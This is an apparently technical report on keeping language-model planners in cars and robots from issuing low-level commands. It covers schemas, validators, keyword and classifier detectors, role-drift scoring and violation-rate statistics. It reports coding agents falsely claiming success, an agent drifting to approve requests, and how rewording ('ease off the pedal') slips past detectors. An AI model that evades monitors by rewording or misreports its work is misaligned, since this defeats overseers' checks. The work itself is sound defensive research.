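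A grammar can also change with the situation. Zhang and colleagues rebuild parts of it while the model writes, using the names valid at that moment. When the model could write any name, all 90 queries in one set of database queries referred to a column that didn't exist. Limiting the model to the database's real column names made this error impossible. Their method reduced the model's writing speed by about 17% on average. A car could use it to remove "change lane right" from the allowed commands whenever it is already in the rightmost lane. Liu, Gong and colleagues instead describe the traffic to the model and rely on it to avoid that command.

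Masking can also change which of the valid outputs the model tends to produce, an effect derived in *Attention Meets Reachability*. Suppose the grammar permits only "reduce target speed" and "keep lane". Without a mask, the model writes "keep lane" 40% of the time and begins with "reduce" the other 60%. After "reduce", it continues with "throttle", which is forbidden, nine times out of ten, and with "target speed" otherwise. If the software discarded invalid outputs and tried again, "reduce target speed" would make up 13% of the results (6 out of every 46). With the mask it makes up 60%, because "reduce" is a permitted beginning and the mask intervenes only at the next word. Many outputs that would have been throttle commands become changes of target speed, which may not suit the situation. A planner tested without its mask may therefore behave quite differently with it.

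The guarantee applies only to the form of a finished output. As Zhang and colleagues note, it does not ensure that the output will finish or that its content will be correct. If the model reaches its length limit halfway through a field, the receiving software gets an incomplete plan.

### MILD: a schema with free text

MILD, the system by Wang and colleagues, is meant to mediate between a driver and a Level 2 car. Such a car may drive assertively in dense traffic without detecting that this makes the driver anxious, and the driver has little insight into why it acts as it does. MILD is supposed to address both problems by advising the driver and suggesting settings for the car.

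Every two seconds, one model summarises the last ten seconds of video from inside and outside the car. The planner, a smaller language model, combines this summary with profiles of the driver and the car and with relevant traffic rules. Wang and colleagues exclude low-level commands from the planner's output to avoid creating new safety or liability problems. The car's existing driving system still handles collision avoidance and emergency stabilisation.

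The planner's output must follow a schema called PolicyAction, which has three parts. The `objectives` part states the aim in one short sentence. The `constraints` part records the legal rules, vehicle limits, driver preferences and contextual evidence that the planner consulted. The `actions` part is a short list of at least one action, and every action has four fields:

- `type` is a choice from a menu: a driving suggestion, a message to the driver, the climate control or the ambient light.
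- `parameters` holds the details, such as the text of a message or a cabin temperature.
- `rationale` explains the choice.
- `evidence` points to the observations or rules that support it.

For the car on the wet road, a valid output might look like this:

```json
{
  "objectives": "Keep a safe gap in heavy rain",
  "constraints": {
    "Legal Regulations": "Keep a safe following distance",
    "Vehicle Limits": "No limit affects this message",
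    "Driver Preferences": "Prefers visual messages",
    "Contextual Evidence": "Heavy rain, dense traffic"
  },
  "actions": [{
    "type": "HMI prompt",
    "parameters": {
      "modality": "visual",
      "text": "The road is wet. Please leave more room ahead."
    },
    "rationale": "The gap to the next car is shrinking.",
    "evidence": {"out_of_cabin_text": ["car ahead has slowed"]}
  }]
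}
```

"HMI" stands for human-machine interface, in this case the car's display. The output becomes invalid if the planner changes the parameters of the action to the following:

```json
"parameters": {
  "modality": "visual",
  "text": "The road is wet. Brake 0.3 and steer 2 degrees left."
}
```

The second version has all the required fields and an allowed `type`. It breaks only the separate ban on low-level commands.

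Constrained decoding could guarantee that each output contains the required fields and uses only options from the menu. Wang and colleagues rely on instructions and training instead, and some outputs in their tests did not fit the schema. Even perfect enforcement of the schema would not block the invalid message, because the `text` field accepts almost any token until the closing quotation mark. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a field that accepted any name left the model 32,451 possible tokens at the first step.

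A stricter grammar could exclude particular strings from the field, but whether a sentence is a command depends on its meaning. Banning the word "brake" would also block useful information such as "the car ahead is braking", and would still allow "press the middle pedal". Banning digits would block "brake 0.3", but it would also block "keep 50 m" and still allow "brake hard". The other free-text fields have the same weakness, so a steering command could also appear in `rationale`.

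Lee and Lee found a similar limit in a study of data sharing between organisations. When a prompt stated the duty to protect certain fields, the protected data still reached the language model in all 105 cases, since an instruction to a model can't keep data out of its input. When a program removed the fields first, the data reached the model in none of the 105 cases. However, values that appeared outside the named fields got through in all seven cases tested. In another of their tests, filtering the list of tools, which worked well for Uppala, made almost no difference to leaks. Protected data leaked in 54 of 219 adversarial trials with filtering and in 56 with a prompt alone, presumably because the data travelled through tools the model was allowed to use.

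MILD's output is not connected to the pedals or the wheel, so the invalid message would not make the car brake. The more likely harm is that a driver reads "steer 2 degrees left" and follows the instruction.

### Symbols instead of sentences

A schema can also leave out any free text that a person or program would act on. Tankersley, Amiri Golilarz and Korivand (2026) take this approach in *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning*, using a simulated robot arm that moves objects on a table. The planner, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, names the task, the object, where it should go, the preferred direction of approach and any objects to avoid. It can also ask for another look at the scene. A validator rejects coordinates, joint angles, gripper widths and waypoints before the arm moves. A visual check at the end, rather than the planner, determines whether the task succeeded.

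If the planner lists a blue block as something to avoid, other software measures the block, adds a margin for the gripper and marks the space as off limits. If a grasp fails, the planner receives a symbolic description of the failure, without measurements, and its revised plan must pass the same validator.

Checking such an output requires little or no understanding of language. If the permitted approaches are "top" and "side", "side, 12 cm above the table" is not on the list. One field still holds a reason, which people can audit. A command in that field does no harm as long as the software that moves the arm ignores the field. MILD's `text` field is different because it is meant to influence what the driver does.

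The arm completed 37 of 40 trials. A baseline without the vision-language model, which helps identify objects, completed 4. Both versions had the same restrictions on the planner, so the comparison can't show whether the restrictions helped.

A driving planner can hardly avoid outputting numbers, such as a following gap. *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) describes one way to handle them in a simulated power grid. A language model chooses a strategy for reducing demand, along with settings such as how strongly to ask households to cut back. Software checks the type of each value and clips numbers to a permitted range, and other programs work out the schedule. Clipping keeps the system running where rejection would leave it without a new plan, though the result may differ from what the model proposed. A car could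 clip a suggested gap in the same way, for instance by raising anything below 40 m to 40 m.

Free text remains in this system too, because the language model also writes the requests to households. The simulation limits how much a message can change a household's willingness to comply, a limit no schema can impose on the reactions of real customers or drivers.

A car's designers could remove the free text by having the planner choose from messages that people have written and approved in advance. For the wet road, a standard request to leave more room would be enough. But with a fixed list, the planner could not explain an unusual situation or fit its reasons to a particular driver, which is much of what MILD is for. Wang and colleagues keep the free text and use a validator to check it for forbidden commands.

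## How are prohibited commands detected in generated text?

Wang and colleagues describe MILD's validator as rule-based but don't say how it recognises a throttle, brake or steering command in the planner's output. A detector can check the names and values of the output's fields, search the text for certain words and numbers, compare the text with examples, or use a second language model to classify it. Field checks and word searches are fast and give the same answer every time, but they can miss commands phrased in ways that nobody thought to list. Comparison with examples and classification by a second model cope better with unusual wording, but they are usually slower and their mistakes are harder to predict.

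### Parsing and field checks

The detector first has to split the output into its fields. It uses a parser, a program that reads text in a fixed format such as JSON and reports an error if the text does not follow that format. Language models often make small formatting errors, such as leaving out a bracket or adding a sentence in front, so developers may add a repair step. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, ordinary code attempts the repair first. If that fails, the software returns the response to the planner with the error message and allows up to three attempts.

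Repairing a planner's output can hide a violation. Suppose the planner writes a valid plan followed by the stray line "brake 0.3", and the repair code discards that line. The repaired plan is harmless, but the planner still produced a prohibited command. The detector should check the exact version that other software will act on, to protect the car, and also the original output, to assess the planner.

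Next, the detector compares the field names and values with a list. A list of forbidden names such as `throttle` and `steering_angle` would miss a field called `target_accel`, so a list of permitted names is safer. *ROSClaw* (2026), a framework that connects language-model agents to robots, allows agents to use only a listed set of the robot's interfaces and limits the speed in direct movement commands. The speed limit alone would not be enough, because an agent could send a movement through another interface or change one of the robot's parameters. The framework also logs the calls it blocks, so developers can see how often an agent attempts them.

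A command can fail a check without being prohibited. *VoiceGuard* (2026) describes a voice-controlled, wheelchair-mounted robot arm whose software checks each command in five steps. It checks the function and its fields, then whether the target is clear, whether the arm has learned the task and may perform it, whether the arm is ready, and whether the step size, speed and reach are within limits. If a detail is missing or ambiguous, the system asks the user to clarify. Any other failure stops the command before the arm moves.

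Such checks take little compute and catch every violation their designers encoded, as *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) points out for industrial processes. But they can't assess a sentence inside a permitted text field.

### Three stems and eight outputs

The simplest check on free text is a keyword search. For example, a detector could flag every output that contains "throttle", "brak" or "steer", where "brak" matches "brake", "brakes" and "braking". The table applies this detector to eight outputs. The fourth is an observation about traffic, the last is a message to the driver, and the others are for the car's software. The last is a violation only if the planner may not advise the driver to use the pedals, so the table has a column for each policy.

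| Output | Flagged? | Violation if the planner may advise the driver? | Violation if it may not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "set throttle to 0.3" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "steer 5 degrees left" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "increase the following gap" | No | No | No |
| "the lead vehicle is braking hard" | Yes | No | No |
| "do not brake suddenly" | Yes | No | No |
| "ease off the pedal" | No | Yes | Yes |
| `target_accel = -2.5` | No | Yes | Yes |
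| "please brake now" (to the driver) | Yes | No | Yes |

The field `target_accel` counts as a violation because it orders a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, which other software only has to convert into brake pressure. "Do not brake suddenly" limits how the controller may brake but doesn't order it to brake.

The detector's accuracy is measured by precision, the share of flagged outputs that are violations, and recall, the share of violations that the detector flags. If the planner may advise the driver, two of the five flagged outputs are violations, and there are four violations in total, so precision is 2/5 and recall is 2/4. If the planner may not advise the driver, the flagged output "please brake now" becomes a fifth violation, and both precision and recall are 3/5. The detector and the text are the same in both cases, so the scores are hard to interpret without knowing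 the policy.

Each error has a fairly simple fix, but each fix can cause a new error.

| Error | Added rule | A new error it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misses `target_accel = -2.5` | Reject fields that are not on the permitted list | Rejects a harmless new field until someone lists it |
| Misses "ease off the pedal" | Add the stem "pedal" | Flags "a cyclist is pedalling ahead" |
| Flags "the lead vehicle is braking hard" | Ignore a stem if another road user is doing the action | Misses "the lead vehicle is braking hard, so do the same" |
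| Flags "do not brake suddenly" | Ignore a stem after "do not", "never" or "avoid" | Misses "do not release the brake" |
| Flags "please brake now" although advice is allowed | Ignore messages to the driver | Misses a command in a message that the car's software also acts on |

If the planner may advise the driver, the first two rules raise recall to 4/4 and precision to 4/7. Adding the rules about other road users and negation raises precision to 4/5, and adding the rule about messages to the driver raises it to 4/4. If the planner may not advise the driver, the first four rules are enough for perfect precision and recall.

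That score would be poor evidence that the detector works, because the rules were written for these eight outputs. A fair test needs outputs that the rule writers haven't seen. For example, Wang and colleagues print a case in which the car is reversing in the rain with an angry, distracted driver, and MILD recommends a "brief safe pause". This is sensible advice to a driver, but it would be close to a brake command if the car's software acted on it. None of the stems, including "pedal", matches it.

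### Numbers, units and rare violations

A detector can also flag a control verb, such as "set", "apply" or "steer", when a number follows within a few words. This rule flags only the first two of the eight outputs. If the planner is allowed to advise the driver, the rule's precision is 2/2 and its recall is 2/4, so it finds no more violations than the stem search but avoids its false alarms.

Units help to distinguish a following gap from a pedal command, because throttle isn't measured in metres. But "degrees" could refer to the steering or to the cabin temperature, which MILD's planner is allowed to set, and a throttle value such as 0.3 has no unit. The rule therefore needs to consider the type of action. It also has to recognise quantities written in words, such as "half throttle".

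Precision also depends on how common violations are. At least half of the eight outputs are violations, which is far more than a reasonable planner should produce. Suppose a detector flags 90% of violations and 2% of harmless outputs. In 1,000 outputs with 100 violations, it flags 90 violations and 18 harmless outputs, so its precision is 83%. With only 10 violations, it flags 9 violations and about 20 harmless outputs, and precision drops to 31%. So as a planner improves, a larger share of the same detector's alarms will be false.

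In a car, these false alarms can keep an urgent warning from reaching the driver. The warning may be needed because "the lead vehicle is braking hard", but the validator rejects the whole output if it flags the word "braking".

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. People label a large set of outputs as violations or harmless. A neural network called an encoder turns each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. Training finds a formula that separates the embeddings of violations from those of harmless outputs. For a new output, the classifier computes the probability of a violation, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the output counts as one. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of violations caught, but also causes more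 false alarms.

A classifier can learn that "ease off the pedal" resembles "reduce the throttle" even if nobody listed the phrase. But it needs training examples of the hard cases, such as harmless sentences about braking. With too few of them, it may learn to do little more than flag the word "brake", which would lead to the same mistakes as the keyword search.

### Distance from a role

Developers can also use embeddings without collecting labelled violations, by measuring how far a text is from examples of what the role permits. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) introduces a method of this kind, Agent Trajectory Control, for teams of language-model agents with roles such as planner, retriever and verifier. The paper uses the term "role drift" for when an agent takes over another agent's function. In one example, an agent that should only carry out approved actions says it will mark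 a request as approved.

For each message, an encoder computes an embedding *z* from the text and the recent conversation. The role is represented by 16 directions in the same space, which come from a description of the role and examples of correct behaviour. All combinations of these directions form the role's subspace, which is comparable to a flat plane in three-dimensional space. The method finds the point in the subspace closest to *z* and squares the distance between them:

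$$D^{\mathrm{out}}=\lVert (I-P)\,z\rVert^2,\qquad P=U(U^\top U)^{\dagger}U^\top$$

The columns of *U* are the role's directions. Multiplying *z* by *P* gives the closest point in the subspace, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *z* unchanged. The symbol † marks a pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that still works if some directions are redundant. For example, suppose the role's subspace is the horizontal axis of a plane and *z* is (0.8, 0.6). The closest point is (0.8, 0), so the squared distance is 0.36. Because the embeddings have length 1, the squared distance is always between 0 and 1.

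ATC adds three more measures to this distance. *D*^leak is the squared length of the part of *z* that lies in the other roles' combined subspace. For *D*^ling, a classifier estimates which speech acts the message performs, such as asserting, verifying or delegating, and ATC adds up its confidence in those the role may not perform. *D*^logic is the number of explicit rules the message breaks. The total, which Maliha and colleagues call role-drift energy, is

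$$E = D^{\mathrm{out}} + D^{\mathrm{leak}} + 0.5\,D^{\mathrm{ling}} + 0.75\,D^{\mathrm{logic}}$$

In a pilot study, Maliha and colleagues labelled messages as in-role or drifted. In-role messages had an average energy of 0.36 and an average distance *D*^out of 0.18, compared with 1.47 and 0.57 for drifted messages. These differences are large, but averages don't show how much the two groups overlap, and the researchers don't report precision or recall.

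The main experiments on ATC measure detection and correction together, because ATC has a language model rewrite messages before the other agents receive them. In the hardest setting, twelve agents from at least five model families worked on simulated business tasks. An automated judge found 93.5% of messages consistent with the agent's role under ATC, compared with 78.2% under the best alternative, a fixed workflow, and 67.4% when the agents only had role prompts. The agents completed 76.4% of tasks with ATC and 66.8% with the fixed workflow.

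Removing the distance *D*^out reduced role consistency to 80.1%, the largest drop for any single component. Removing the explicit rules reduced it to 86.8%, so the rules helped even with the embedding. Consistency also depended on the energy threshold above which ATC rewrote messages. At a threshold of 0.5, ATC rewrote about a quarter of all messages and consistency was 85.1%. At 0.2, it rewrote 73% and consistency was 92.1%. In-role messages in the pilot had an average energy of 0.36, so the lower threshold probably caught many that needed no change.

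ATC could easily miss a single short command in a longer text. Suppose an explanation has ten sentences and its embedding is roughly the average of theirs. Nine sentences share one direction inside the role's subspace, and the tenth, "brake 0.3", is entirely outside it. After rescaling the embedding to length 1, the squared distance is 0.1² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.012, far below the pilot's average for acceptable messages. Real encoders don't simply average sentences, but a few words among many may still have little effect on the embedding.

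Scoring each sentence separately would reduce this problem, but "brake gently" and "do not brake" might still have similar embeddings because both are about braking. The leakage measure compares a message with the language of other agents. A car's controller doesn't write messages, so to use the leakage measure here, developers would have to supply sample commands. Maliha and colleagues acknowledge that ATC may miss subtle drift if the examples or rules for a role are incomplete, and they did not test it on vehicle commands.

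### A language model as judge

To use a language model as a judge, the developer writes a prompt that defines a low-level command, states the policy on advice to the driver and gives a few examples. The software adds the planner's output to the prompt, and the judge returns a verdict and a reason. A capable judge should be able to identify "do not release the brake" as an order to keep braking, which the negation rule would miss.

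*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) compared a judge with a simple program, but for another kind of violation. The study concerns coding agents that work unattended and report success when they have failed. In Deng's system, a language model turns the user's goal into a plan with a test for each step, and the agent may report success only after passing the tests. This safeguard fails if the plan omits part of the goal. One weak model, for instance, changed the file name `hello.py` to `hellopy.py` and left out a test file the user had asked for.

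Deng built two auditors to check plans before the work starts. One, the static auditor, is a 61-line script that searches the plan for every Python file name in the goal. If the goal mentions tests or inputs that the program must reject, the script also searches for related words. The other auditor is a small language model that compares the goal with the plan. Deng tried both on seven tasks with the weak model as planner.

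| | No auditor | Static auditor | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per plan | None | About 1 millisecond | About 3 seconds |
| Model calls per plan | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plans blocked | None | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| False reports of success | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Genuine successes | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Both auditors eliminated the false reports, but so would a program that rejected every plan. The planner also wrote new plans for each run, so the two auditors didn't examine the same seven plans. Both also rejected the three plans behind the original false reports and accepted a strong model's plans for the same tasks, which is somewhat more informative. The judge also found errors that the script wasn't designed to catch, such as a plan to print the numbers up to 100 when the goal said 15. But in a later set of 35 runs with both auditors, false alarms blocked seven that would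 have produced correct code.

Detecting low-level commands is harder than the static auditor's task. The auditor could search for the exact file name given in the goal, but nobody can list in advance every way to tell a car to slow down. A judge's ability to interpret language should therefore be more useful for detecting role violations, though this small comparison can't confirm it. Some features of Deng's judge are worth copying in any case. It is a different model from the planner, it has no tools, and it must give its verdict on one line, with the plan failing if the answer is unreadable.

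A language-model judge can also make results worse. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language-model agents on 20 fault scenarios in a simulated chemical plant. With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when the agent's actions went unchecked, 7 when fixed rules checked them, and 15 when a language-model judge did. With three other models, validation reduced the number of stops to between 5 and 8, so the increase may be specific to the small model. These judges had to decide whether an action suited the state of the plant, which is harder than recognising a command.

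Sometimes a command's text doesn't give the judge enough information to decide whether the command is prohibited. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested this with commands to industrial machines. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when a protective light beam is clear but not when something interrupts it. The study paired each of 15 commands with two machine states that required opposite verdicts. Without the machine's state, none of the four models could reliably tell the two cases apart, even when the prompt included the safety rules. When the prompt also included the state, the models got both verdicts right for 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs.

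Accuracy alone would have been misleading here. Given only the commands, one model allowed all 50 cases and another refused all 50. They scored 34% and 66% only because 33 of the cases called for refusal.

"Please brake now" poses the same problem as the machine commands. A detector that receives only these three words can't distinguish advice to the driver from an instruction to the car. It also needs information about who or what will receive the text, and a good test set should include the same words with different recipients. Such information isn't always enough, since Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the cases in Taukoor and colleagues' test even with the rules and the machine's state available.

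A judge may also give different verdicts on identical calls, so Taukoor and colleagues called each model five times and took the most common answer. Repeating calls this way would be slow in a car. MILD updates its plan every two seconds, so a judge that takes three seconds per call, like Deng's, would fall behind unless several calls ran in parallel.

### Combining the checks

A combined detector can run the cheap checks first and call the judge only for doubtful cases:

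```text
function check(output, policy):
    plan = parse(output)
    if plan is unreadable:
        return INVALID
    if plan contains a forbidden field:        # target_accel
        return VIOLATION
    if plan does not fit the schema:
        return INVALID

    doubtful = false
    for each text in plan that the policy covers:
        if text is for the driver and policy allows driver advice:
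            skip to the next text
        if text has a control verb followed by a number:
            return VIOLATION                   # "set throttle to 0.3"
        if text contains a stem or classifier(text) > 0.2:
            doubtful = true

    if doubtful:
        return judge(plan, policy)             # no clear answer = VIOLATION
    return CLEAN
```

The check for forbidden fields runs before the schema check so that an output containing `target_accel` counts as a role violation. The schema check would also reject `target_accel`, as it would any unknown field, but the error would count as a formatting mistake.

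The simple checks already identify the first two of the eight outputs and `target_accel` as violations, so these three don't go to the judge. "Increase the following gap" should pass without a judge. "The lead vehicle is braking hard" and "do not brake suddenly" go to the judge, which replaces the rules about other road users and negation. "Please brake now" goes to the judge only if the planner is not allowed to advise the driver. "Ease off the pedal" contains none of the three stems, so it goes to the judge only if the classifier gives it a probability above 0.2.

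Deng recommends a different arrangement, in which the judge examines every plan that the static auditor passes. This saves time only when the static auditor rejects many plans. In one test, it rejected all seven of the weak model's plans, so none reached the judge. Deng's main text says that strong models' plans also skip the judge. The design implies the opposite, and an appendix confirms that these plans pass the static check and go to the judge.

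A good driving planner's outputs would mostly be harmless, so Deng's arrangement would send nearly all of them to the judge. The pseudocode above calls the judge far less often, but the judge never examines a command that both the stems and the classifier miss. Developers can estimate how often this happens by having people review a random sample of the outputs that passed, then correct the measured violation rate.

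### Which text to check

A planner's output can contain values for software, messages for the driver and explanations for auditors. The fields that software executes need the strictest checks, because a missed command there can move the car. These fields are also the easiest to check, since each has a fixed meaning and a limited range of values.

Explanations are harder to check because they often have to mention braking. A stem search would therefore produce many false alarms in fields such as MILD's `rationale` and `evidence`.

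If an explanation contains a real command, such as "the gap is closing, so brake at 0.3", Wang and colleagues' ban makes the output invalid. But like a command in the reason field of Tankersley and colleagues' robot-arm system, it has no direct effect if no software acts on it and the driver never sees it. For a system already on the road, logging such a command may therefore be better than discarding an otherwise useful warning. The log would also be useful if a later version displayed the explanations to the driver.

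Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and neither the driver nor the car receives this text. A planner might write "I could brake at 0.3, but I may only give advice" and then recommend a larger gap. This planner has followed its role, so a detector that counted "I could brake at 0.3" as a violation would be wrong. If developers trained the model with that detector, the model might learn to leave such sentences out of its reasoning without making better decisions.

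The planner's reasoning can still help people work out whether an ambiguous output, such as "brief safe pause", was meant as advice or as an instruction to stop the car. But not every commercial provider discloses its model's reasoning, so a detector that depends on it won't work with every planner. ATC doesn't need the reasoning because it checks only the finished message.

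## How is the rate of violations measured?

Engineers can count violations per output, per action, per drive or per hour, and the same planner's rate can look low with one unit and high with another. The measured rate also depends on the scenes in the test and on the detector's mistakes. A low rate may be weak evidence that violations are rare if the test was short or all the outputs came from a few drives.

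### One log, several rates

Suppose a planner updates its plan every two seconds, as MILD does, and engineers record ten drives of half an hour each. The log contains 9,000 outputs with two actions each. In drive 3, the planner issues a low-level command to brake in 40 consecutive outputs, over 80 seconds. Drive 7 has four consecutive outputs with low-level commands, and drive 9 has one. In nine of these 45 outputs, both actions contain a low-level command, so 54 actions are violations.

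| Unit | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 45 of 9,000 | 0.5% |
| Action | 54 of 18,000 | 0.3% |
| Drive | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Hour | 45 outputs in 5 hours | 9 per hour |
| Hour, counting consecutive violations as one episode | 3 episodes in 5 hours | 0.6 per hour |

The rate per output is the most useful for comparing two planners on the same scenes. Adding harmless actions to each plan lowers the rate per action. The hourly rate depends on the update interval, so at the same rate per output, a planner that updated every four seconds would have half as many violations per hour as one that updated every two seconds. Longer drives raise the rate per drive.

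Converting one rate into another requires knowing how the violations cluster. If each output independently had a 0.5% chance of a violation, about 99% of half-hour drives would contain at least one, but only 30% of the drives in this log do.

The rate also depends on whether outputs that don't fit the schema are counted. Wang and colleagues count violations only among valid outputs. Suppose 600 of 1,000 outputs are valid and 12 of those contain a low-level command, while 60 of the 400 invalid outputs contain one. The rate is 2% among valid outputs and 7.2% among all outputs. The lower figure is reasonable if the software discards every invalid output, but the higher one better describes how often the planner produces low-level commands.

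### Scenes that invite a low-level command

The test needs to include emergencies, because a planner is unlikely to mention the brake on an empty road in good weather. If every scene were like that, a planner that orders full braking whenever a child runs into the road could still have a very low violation rate. The test also needs drivers who say "just brake for me" or claim to be engineers with permission to test the steering. Some inputs should contain throttle or brake readings that the planner might copy into its answer.

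Each of these scenes needs at least one acceptable answer, such as an urgent warning to the driver. Otherwise the test measures only whether the planner gives no answer.

The overall rate depends largely on the mix of scenes. Suppose a planner commits violations in 10% of its outputs in emergencies and 0.1% of its outputs in ordinary scenes. If half the test scenes are emergencies, the measured rate is about 5%. On the road, where perhaps one output in a thousand concerns an emergency, the rate would be about 0.11%. Both figures are correct, but each applies only to its own mix of scenes, so it's best to report the rate for each kind of scene separately.

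### Correcting for the detector's errors

The share of outputs that a detector flags is usually not the true violation rate, because the detector misses some violations and flags some harmless outputs. Let *p* be the true rate and *q* the flagged share. The detector's sensitivity, *Se*, is another name for its recall, and its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of harmless outputs it passes. The flagged outputs consist of detected violations and false alarms:

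$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

Collecting the terms with *p* gives *q* = *p*(*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*), and therefore

$$p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long used for medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models that grade other models' answers.

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 38 of 1,000 outputs, the true rate is (0.038 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.018 / 0.88, or about 2.0%. There are then roughly 20 violations, of which the detector caught 18 and missed two. The other 20 flags, about half the total, are false alarms.

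Developers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty to the measured rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this. Suppose the two values came from 100 labelled violations and 200 labelled harmless outputs. The 95% interval for the true rate then runs from 0 to about 4.5%, so the estimate of 2.0% is much less precise than it looks. With 2,000 harmless outputs and the same specificity, the interval narrows to between 0.7% and 3.8%. When violations are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so labelling more harmless outputs narrows the interval more than labelling more violations. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how many more violations and harmless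 outputs to label.

With only 38 flags, people could also check every one by hand, which would remove the false alarms and leave only the missed violations to estimate.

The correction gives a negative rate if the detector flags fewer outputs than its false-alarm rate predicts, as with 15 flags in 1,000 outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction to estimate how often reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points, sets negative results to zero. Here, zero would mean only that the violation rate is too low for the detector to distinguish from its false alarms.

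Reusing one planner's sensitivity and specificity for another planner is a more serious problem. Suppose training teaches a planner to write "ease off the pedal" instead of "brake", and the detector's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.45. The true violation rate stays at 2%, but the flagged share falls to 2.9%. Correcting that share with the old values gives 1.0%, so the training appears to have halved the violations when it only changed their wording.

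Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of error in real data. The study measured judge quality by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, the denominator of the formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. Using one set of error rates for both models made the more accurate model look clearly worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model and reporting it with a confidence interval. Developers who want to show that training reduced violations should therefore label outputs from before and after training.

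### What zero violations prove

Suppose a planner produces 500 outputs with no violations. If the true rate is *p* and the outputs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^500. This probability equals 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, so 0.6% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of outputs approximates this limit. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99%, the limit would be about 0.9%.

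A planner that updates every two seconds produces 1,800 outputs an hour, so a rate of 0.6% would mean about 11 violations an hour. To bring the upper limit below one violation an hour, the planner would have to produce about 5,400 independent outputs without a violation. To bring it below one violation in a thousand hours, it would have to produce about 5.4 million.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. For a planner, thoroughness depends mostly on the detector's sensitivity. If the detector misses half of all violations and flags none of 500 outputs, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 1.2%.

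A detector with a specificity of 0.98 should raise about ten false alarms in 500 harmless outputs. If it flags nothing, its specificity is probably higher than the developers thought, or it isn't working.

### Why plans from one drive are not independent

At one plan every two seconds, 500 outputs cover less than 17 minutes and could all come from a single drive, with the same driver, road and weather. Each MILD plan is also based on ten seconds of video, eight of which it shares with the previous plan. If one plan contains a brake command, the next is more likely to contain one too, as in drive 3 of the log.

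Statisticians call such groups of related observations clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for their effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+\rho\,(n-1)$$

Here *n* is the average number of outputs per drive and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same drive. If the 500 outputs come from ten drives of 50 outputs each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the outputs carry about as much information as 85 independent ones. With zero violations, the upper limit rises from 0.6% to roughly 3.5%, or 64 violations an hour.

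Evaluators often overlook clusters of related test items. For example, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) concludes that some published confidence intervals are probably too narrow for reading tests with several questions about each passage.

A common remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, draws whole clusters rather than single observations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* combines this with the correction for detector error, using scientific papers as the clusters. For driving, the procedure would be:

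1. Draw as many drives as the log contains, at random, allowing the same drive to come up more than once.
2. Pool all outputs from these drives and calculate the flagged share.
3. Draw new values for sensitivity and specificity, to reflect the limited number of labelled outputs.
4. Apply the correction formula.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

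Clustering makes the rate in the log above much more uncertain, even without detector error. Treating the 9,000 outputs as independent gives an interval of 0.35% to 0.65% around the rate of 0.5%. Resampling the ten drives instead gives an interval of 0 to about 1.4%, because the result depends mostly on how often drive 3 is drawn.

Ten drives are too few even for this method, since *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. For small clustered test sets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly.

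The bootstrap also can't estimate uncertainty from a log without violations, since every resample would contain none. Counting drives instead of outputs avoids this. If 60 independent drives contain no violations, then with 95% confidence, at most about 5% of similar drives would contain one.

### Forbidden answers in puzzle plans

*GRASP* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) measured comparable violations outside driving, in planners that write numbered steps for another system to carry out. The prompts allow a plan to explain how to find an answer but not to state it. The researchers counted a leak whenever the final answer appeared anywhere in a plan. They compared their own system, also called GRASP, with several others, including a version of an earlier system called PlanGEN.

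| | GRASP | PlanGEN |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic): plans with a leak | 31 | 145 |
| Accuracy | 58.0% | 41.6% |
| Accuracy with leaks counted as failures | 55.7% | 27.1% |
| Calendar tasks: plans with a leak | 0 | 103 |
| Accuracy | 74.3% | 72.3% |
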